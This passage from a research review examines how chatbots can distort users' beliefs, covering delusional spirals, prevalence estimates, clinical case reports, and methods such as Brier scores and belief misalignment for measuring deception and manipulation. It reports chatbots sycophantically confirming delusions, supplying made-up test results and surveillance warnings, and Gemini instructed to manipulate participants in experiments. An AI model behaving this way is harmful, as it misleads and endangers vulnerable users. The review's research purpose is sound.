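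In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Moore and colleagues say that many of their participants took part in these interviews and that the accounts matched the logs. That agreement makes it less likely that the logs misrepresent events, but the three studies aren't independent samples.

### How often it happens

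Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distorted beliefs in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. It rated a conversation as severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

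Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 severe cases. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

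Among the moderate and severe cases, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. The conversations were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. False beliefs of this kind are more ordinary than belief in a secret mathematical formula, and possibly more common. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to other conversations. OpenAI used the same kind of feedback in its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

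The 0.076% rate of severe cases could be too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "severe" counts as agreement. Severe ratings are also so rare that if the model wrongly gave one to just one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the total.

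Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048% figure is probably an underestimate, because their method examined one conversation at a time and would miss a belief that grew over dozens of chats, and because a user who acts on a false belief may never return to mention it. Anthropic employees did much of the work, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week, according to a Wired report listed by the AI Incident Database. Even half a million people would be about 0.06% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, though it looks close to them, because OpenAI counted people instead of conversations and included crises whatever their cause. Many of these users may have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

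### Reports from clinics

Clinical records can provide a diagnosis and a medical history, which chat logs lack. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched case notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Chatbot use appears in such notes only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician wrote it down. The notes also cover only people who were already receiving psychiatric care.

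*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then asked it for personal advice. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He entered a psychiatric ward, recovered gradually after leaving it, and seven months later had no symptoms and a full-time job.

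Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The lack of psychiatric history and drug use removes two common explanations. But nobody has a history of mania before their first episode, which commonly occurs in young adulthood. Mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so the eight weeks of intense chatting could partly have been an early symptom.

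### Creating, worsening or recording delusions

The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to the reporting on Torres. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. New technologies have long appeared in delusions without causing them. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television.

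Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to a person's delusion. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who had treated 12 hospital patients with what he considered AI-induced psychosis, says in The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* that the technology might not introduce a delusion, but accepts the patient's account as true and reflects it back. Joseph Pierre, another psychiatrist, says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that such cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. He adds that they can also occur in people without such problems, typically those who chat for hours and neglect sleep and social contact.

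In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that when people rely on a chatbot to help them think and remember, as they already do with notebooks and phones, false beliefs can emerge from the joint activity. People can then come to "hallucinate with" AI, and the error need not belong to the person or the machine alone. The chatbot may introduce the error, or it may sustain and elaborate one that the user brought. Because the chatbot also responds like another person, a belief discussed with it can feel shared in a way that one written in a diary doesn't.

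Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist, draws a similar contrast in an article published by the Pulitzer Center. He says people have had delusions about machines for a very long time, but are now probably having them with machines for the first time. This describes well how Brooks's belief developed, but it does not establish whether chatbots cause people to become delusional, because someone who built a delusion with a chatbot might have developed a different one alone.

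ChatGPT probably did more than record beliefs Brooks already held. It supplied the false test results and the warnings about surveillance, and some of his friends, who knew about the discovery mainly through him, were drawn in too. Clinicians disagree about his condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, noted that he had been using cannabis, and thought ChatGPT had made an initially small problem much worse. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

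The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. Brooks kept asking for evidence and gave up his belief soon after another chatbot contradicted it. He may therefore have been closer to Chandra and colleagues' rational user, misled by a source he trusted, than to a patient with a delusion. Torres, who exchanged one false belief for another, resembles the rational user less.

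None of the studies has the comparison groups needed to decide between these views. Logs from people who chatted just as much but stayed well would show whether the chatbots in the 19 spirals behaved unusually. Data on patients who became delusional without using a chatbot would show whether episodes that involve one last longer or occur in people at lower risk. To find out whether chatbots worsen existing illness, researchers would also need to follow people with a psychotic disorder, both chatbot users and non-users, and record their symptoms before heavy use begins.

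## How distorted belief is measured, with a worked example

To determine how far AI distorts beliefs, researchers need both better comparison groups and a choice of what to measure. They can count a chatbot's false statements, record how far people's beliefs move, or check whether those beliefs become less accurate. The choice matters because a conversation can look harmless by one measure and damaging by another.

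### Four measures

Suppose participants say how likely they think each of several statements is to be true, from 0 to 100%, before and after a chat. The simplest measure is

change in belief = belief after − belief before

This gives the size and direction of the shift, but not whether the person ended up closer to the truth. For that, researchers need to include both true and false statements, and can then calculate

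true-false difference = average belief in true statements − average belief in false statements

Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart scores 0, and someone who always can, and is certain of it, scores 100 points.

The Brier score measures accuracy directly. Truth counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − truth)²

Lower scores are better. A person who is certain and always right scores 0, one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and one who is certain and always wrong scores 1. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so 90% belief in a false statement scores 0.81, more than three times the score for 50% belief.

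Calibration is the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person rates 100 statements as 70% likely to be true, about 70 of them will be true. Checking this takes many statements. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. On a quiz where half the statements are true, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. They also almost stopped declining to answer, an effect that a survey without a "don't know" option would have missed.

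### A worked example

Suppose a group of people ask a chatbot about a new diet. Before and after the chat, they rate one true claim and one false claim about the diet.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief in the false claim | 40% | 55% |
| Average belief in the true claim | 60% | 65% |
| True-false difference | 20 points | 10 points |
| Mean Brier score | 0.16 | 0.21 |

If everyone holds the average belief, the Brier scores are

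before: (0.40² + 0.40²) ÷ 2 = 0.16

after: (0.55² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 0.2125

The true claim contributes 0.40² and 0.35² because people were 40 and then 35 points short of certainty.

Researchers who asked only about the true claim would correctly report that the chatbot had taught people something, but they would miss the harm, which is the larger shift toward the false claim. Adding up the changes while ignoring their direction would also mislead, since a total movement of 20 points could equally come from people becoming better informed.

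The true-false difference detects the harm here but would miss an equal shift in belief in both claims. If people had become more credulous and belief in both had risen by 15 points, the difference would still be 20, but the Brier score would have worsened to 0.18. A 15-point fall in both from excessive distrust would produce the same two numbers. Researchers therefore need to report belief in true and false claims separately, as well as any combined score.

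Averages can also hide the people who end up worst off. Suppose that after the chat half the group is 95% sure of the false claim and the other half only 15% sure. The average is still 55%, but the mean squared error on that claim is 0.46, compared with 0.30 if everyone were at 55%. The difference is the variance of people's beliefs:

average squared error = (average belief − truth)² + variance

Calculating the Brier score for each person before averaging includes this spread.

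To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would still have to subtract any change in a control group.

### When every claim is true

Persuasion experiments that score a chatbot's claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy may report either the average score or the share of claims that pass by scoring above 50. If every claim scored 55, the average would be only 55, but all of them would pass. The 95.7% pass rate in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* therefore doesn't show how many claims were fully accurate.

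Perfect scores would not rule out a false impression either. Suppose crime in a city rose in three of the past 12 years and fell in the other nine. If a chatbot describes only the three increases, every claim may score 100, but a reader who takes those years as typical will conclude that crime is rising.

One remedy is to ask people what they concluded, for example in how many of the 12 years they think crime rose. Another is to compare their answers with those of people who saw a balanced account, here the full record. Suppose people who read nothing guess six years on average, those who saw the full record say four, and those who used the chatbot say eight. The chatbot then looks twice as misleading compared with the full record (a four-year gap) as compared with reading nothing (a two-year gap). If its users had instead said six, comparing them with people who read nothing would show no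 effect, even though the full record would have left them better informed.

A balanced account has to reflect the evidence, even if that means giving one side more space. Here it would describe three rises and nine falls. Experts who disagree about the evidence may also disagree about what a balanced account would contain.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure based on the listener's beliefs. They had language models play both sides of a conversation. In one task, a seller who knew five facts about a house tried to persuade a buyer to view it. Another model reported what the buyer would believe about each fact at each point. The researchers then calculated

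belief misalignment = (distance from truth after − distance from truth before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

The distance is the gap between belief and truth, added up over all the facts. In the diet example, it rises from 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 to 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90. If the chatbot had sent five messages, the misalignment would be this increase of 0.10 divided by 5, or 0.02 per message. A positive result means the listener moved away from the truth.

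The tasks rank very differently by this measure than by the share of messages containing a falsehood. The scores below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Share of messages with a falsehood | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over items | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Asking for a charitable donation | 0.17 | 0.51 |

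Bargaining had the most falsehoods and the least misalignment, while the charity task showed the reverse. Results varied widely within each task, but we would expect this pattern if falsehoods and misleading impressions are partly separate problems.

As a check, 20 people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with a measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction, and 0.61 with the falsehood count. With so few dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

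Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep misalignment low. On the house task, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version tuned to follow instructions, but its success at the task also dropped from 0.53 to 0.40. Training and testing used the same measure, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy a simulated listener.

The main weakness is that the calculation uses no real person's beliefs. The human raters judged how deceptive the speaker was but did not report what they would have believed. The simulated listener had no reason for suspicion, and the models are now old. The measure also covers only the facts on the researchers' list. A buyer could be right about all five features of the house and still wrongly conclude that it was good value.

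The published scores are also easy to misread. The average misalignment of 0.41 across models and tasks doesn't mean that 41% of beliefs were false. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of their messages, matches the average of a different measure, in which a language model judged whether each message was deceptive.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Google DeepMind tested manipulation on real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Each one worked as follows:

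1. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, such as how to split money between a steady fund and a risky one.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to the chatbot for at least five exchanges, while the third read a set of cards.
3. In one chatbot group, Gemini had a hidden goal and an instruction to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. In the other it had the same kind of goal, with an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive.
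4. Participants rated their view again, then chose whether to act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. If half of a chatbot group changed sides (odds of 1 to 1) and a third of the card group did (1 to 2), the odds ratio would be 2.

The chatbot had its strongest effects on investment, where both versions beat the cards at strengthening views, getting people to switch sides and getting them to stake bonus money. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on beliefs and on willingness to sign a petition, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The effects were weakest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view, though the manipulative version got more people to switch sides than the cards did. Results in India mostly differed from those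 in the UK and the US.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version, but more tactics did not reliably mean more influence. Users tended to move less toward the chatbot's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, though the researchers had not randomly assigned individual tactics. Counting tactics, like counting falsehoods, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on users.

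These tests measure movement toward an assigned side, whether or not that side is wrong. The funds were invented, and choosing the steady one over the risky one doesn't require a false belief. The cards were also one-sided, so the results measure what the chatbot added to static persuasion, not how far it moved people from the views they would have held after a fair account. The cards worked unusually well on health, which may partly explain the chatbot's weak result there. Counting changes of side also ignores the size of the shift, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but one from 5 to 49 does not.

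Pooling persuasion studies doesn't show whether people became better or worse informed, because a correction and a deception that shift belief by the same amount count equally in the average. For example, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans, with large differences between studies.

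### Participants who guess the purpose

Researchers usually sort threats to a study's validity into four groups: whether the statistics support the result, whether the treatment caused it, whether the study measured what it meant to, and whether the result holds elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bases its guidance on these four groups and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

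Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. This is most likely when a chatbot openly argues a case and participants rate their opinion on the same issue on a slider straight afterwards. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, such compliance might explain some of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect, whereas most people in the covert group had few clues to what the study was about.

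A cover story can reduce answers given merely to be polite. Google DeepMind told participants in the investment studies that they were testing a new platform. Asking people to give up money also helps, because a polite answer then costs them more. Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones. People then sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often, although they still declined far less often than people without AI. An experiment without such stakes may therefore overstate how much people rely on AI when mistakes have consequences, but may be realistic for idle questions.

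### Machine judges

Random errors by a machine judge usually make differences look smaller. Suppose that 30% of one chatbot's claims and 10% of another's are inaccurate, and that the judge correctly labels 90% of accurate claims and 90% of inaccurate ones. The measured rates will be 34% and 18%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 16.

Errors that favour one side are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Kim and colleagues' finding about correlated errors also makes it likely that a judge will share some of the chatbot's mistakes. If both have learned the same misconception, the judge will mark it as accurate, so the most widespread errors will be the hardest to detect.

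Comparing the judge's labels with people's reveals some of these problems. For the DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against 5,401 human labels, all from policy conversations, so they used it only on those conversations. People can also miss things, particularly in technical claims.

### Selective drop-out

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if people drop out. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 people out of 100 more confident of a falsehood by 50 points each and leaves the rest unaffected. The average effect is 10 points. If half of the 20 stop answering surveys, the average among the remaining 90 people is 500/90, or about 5.6 points. The estimate would instead be too high if people who resist the chatbot get annoyed and leave.

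Researchers can report drop-out in each group and calculate the effect under the worst plausible assumptions about those who left. They also need to publish who was screened out and when. The corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* contain 2,094 screened participants, 96 fewer than the 2,190 in the original study. A loss of about 4% could not by itself explain that study's large effects, but it could matter in a study with a barely significant result.

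### Disputed standards of truth

Whether a change of belief counts as harm depends on whether researchers classify the claim as true or false. If later research showed that the supposedly false claim in the diet example was true, the same answers would give a Brier score that improved from 0.26 to 0.16. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues have this problem because some participants chose theories that the evidence has not settled. Repeating the analysis without those theories would show how much the result depends on them.

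One way to avoid the dispute is to ask people for forecasts, because events eventually reveal the answer. Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans were paid for accuracy in predicting whether approval of President Trump's handling of certain issues would rise or fall. Some had no AI, and others could use an assistant. In half of the assistant groups, the assistant had access to an earlier interview about the participant's political views. One outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was unreasonable, so this approach works best with many separate questions. Forecasts also can't test beliefs about the past, such as whether an election was stolen.

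Using invented facts, like those about the house, leaves no doubt about what is true. But real misperceptions are hard to change in large part because of people's earlier beliefs and loyalties, and people have none about an invented house.

### Immediate correction

Research ethics normally require researchers to tell participants about any deception and correct it. After the DeepMind studies, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a comprehension quiz. The debriefing protects participants, but it also prevents researchers from observing how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted.

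Researchers could instead survey people who met a falsehood outside the study, but those people have no randomised control group.

### The designs against the five tests

The table compares how well each main design can apply the five tests of a systematic false belief. The entries for experiments assume random assignment and a suitable control group.

| Design | False | Caused by the system | One direction | Recurs | Lasts |
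|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | By assumption | By assumption | Within the model | Across simulated users | Depends on assumptions about forgetting |
| Survey experiments | Yes, if the questions have settled answers | Yes | Yes, though researchers often choose the direction | Across participants, under set conditions | Rarely tested beyond a few weeks |
| Field experiments with chatbots | Possible, but Velez and colleagues measured opinions | Yes | Yes | In near-ordinary use | Possible with later surveys |
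| Feed experiments | Sometimes, through knowledge questions | Yes for individuals, but not for network-wide effects | Yes | Across users of one platform | Possible with later surveys |
| Audits | Only whether the answers are false | No, because nobody's belief is measured | Yes, with matched claims for each side | Across questions and sessions | No |
| Chat logs | Often, from what users write | No | For the users studied | Across a user's sessions | Only while the user keeps writing |
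| Case reports | Often | No | For one person | Across a person's sessions, but without a rate for all users | Sometimes, through follow-up |
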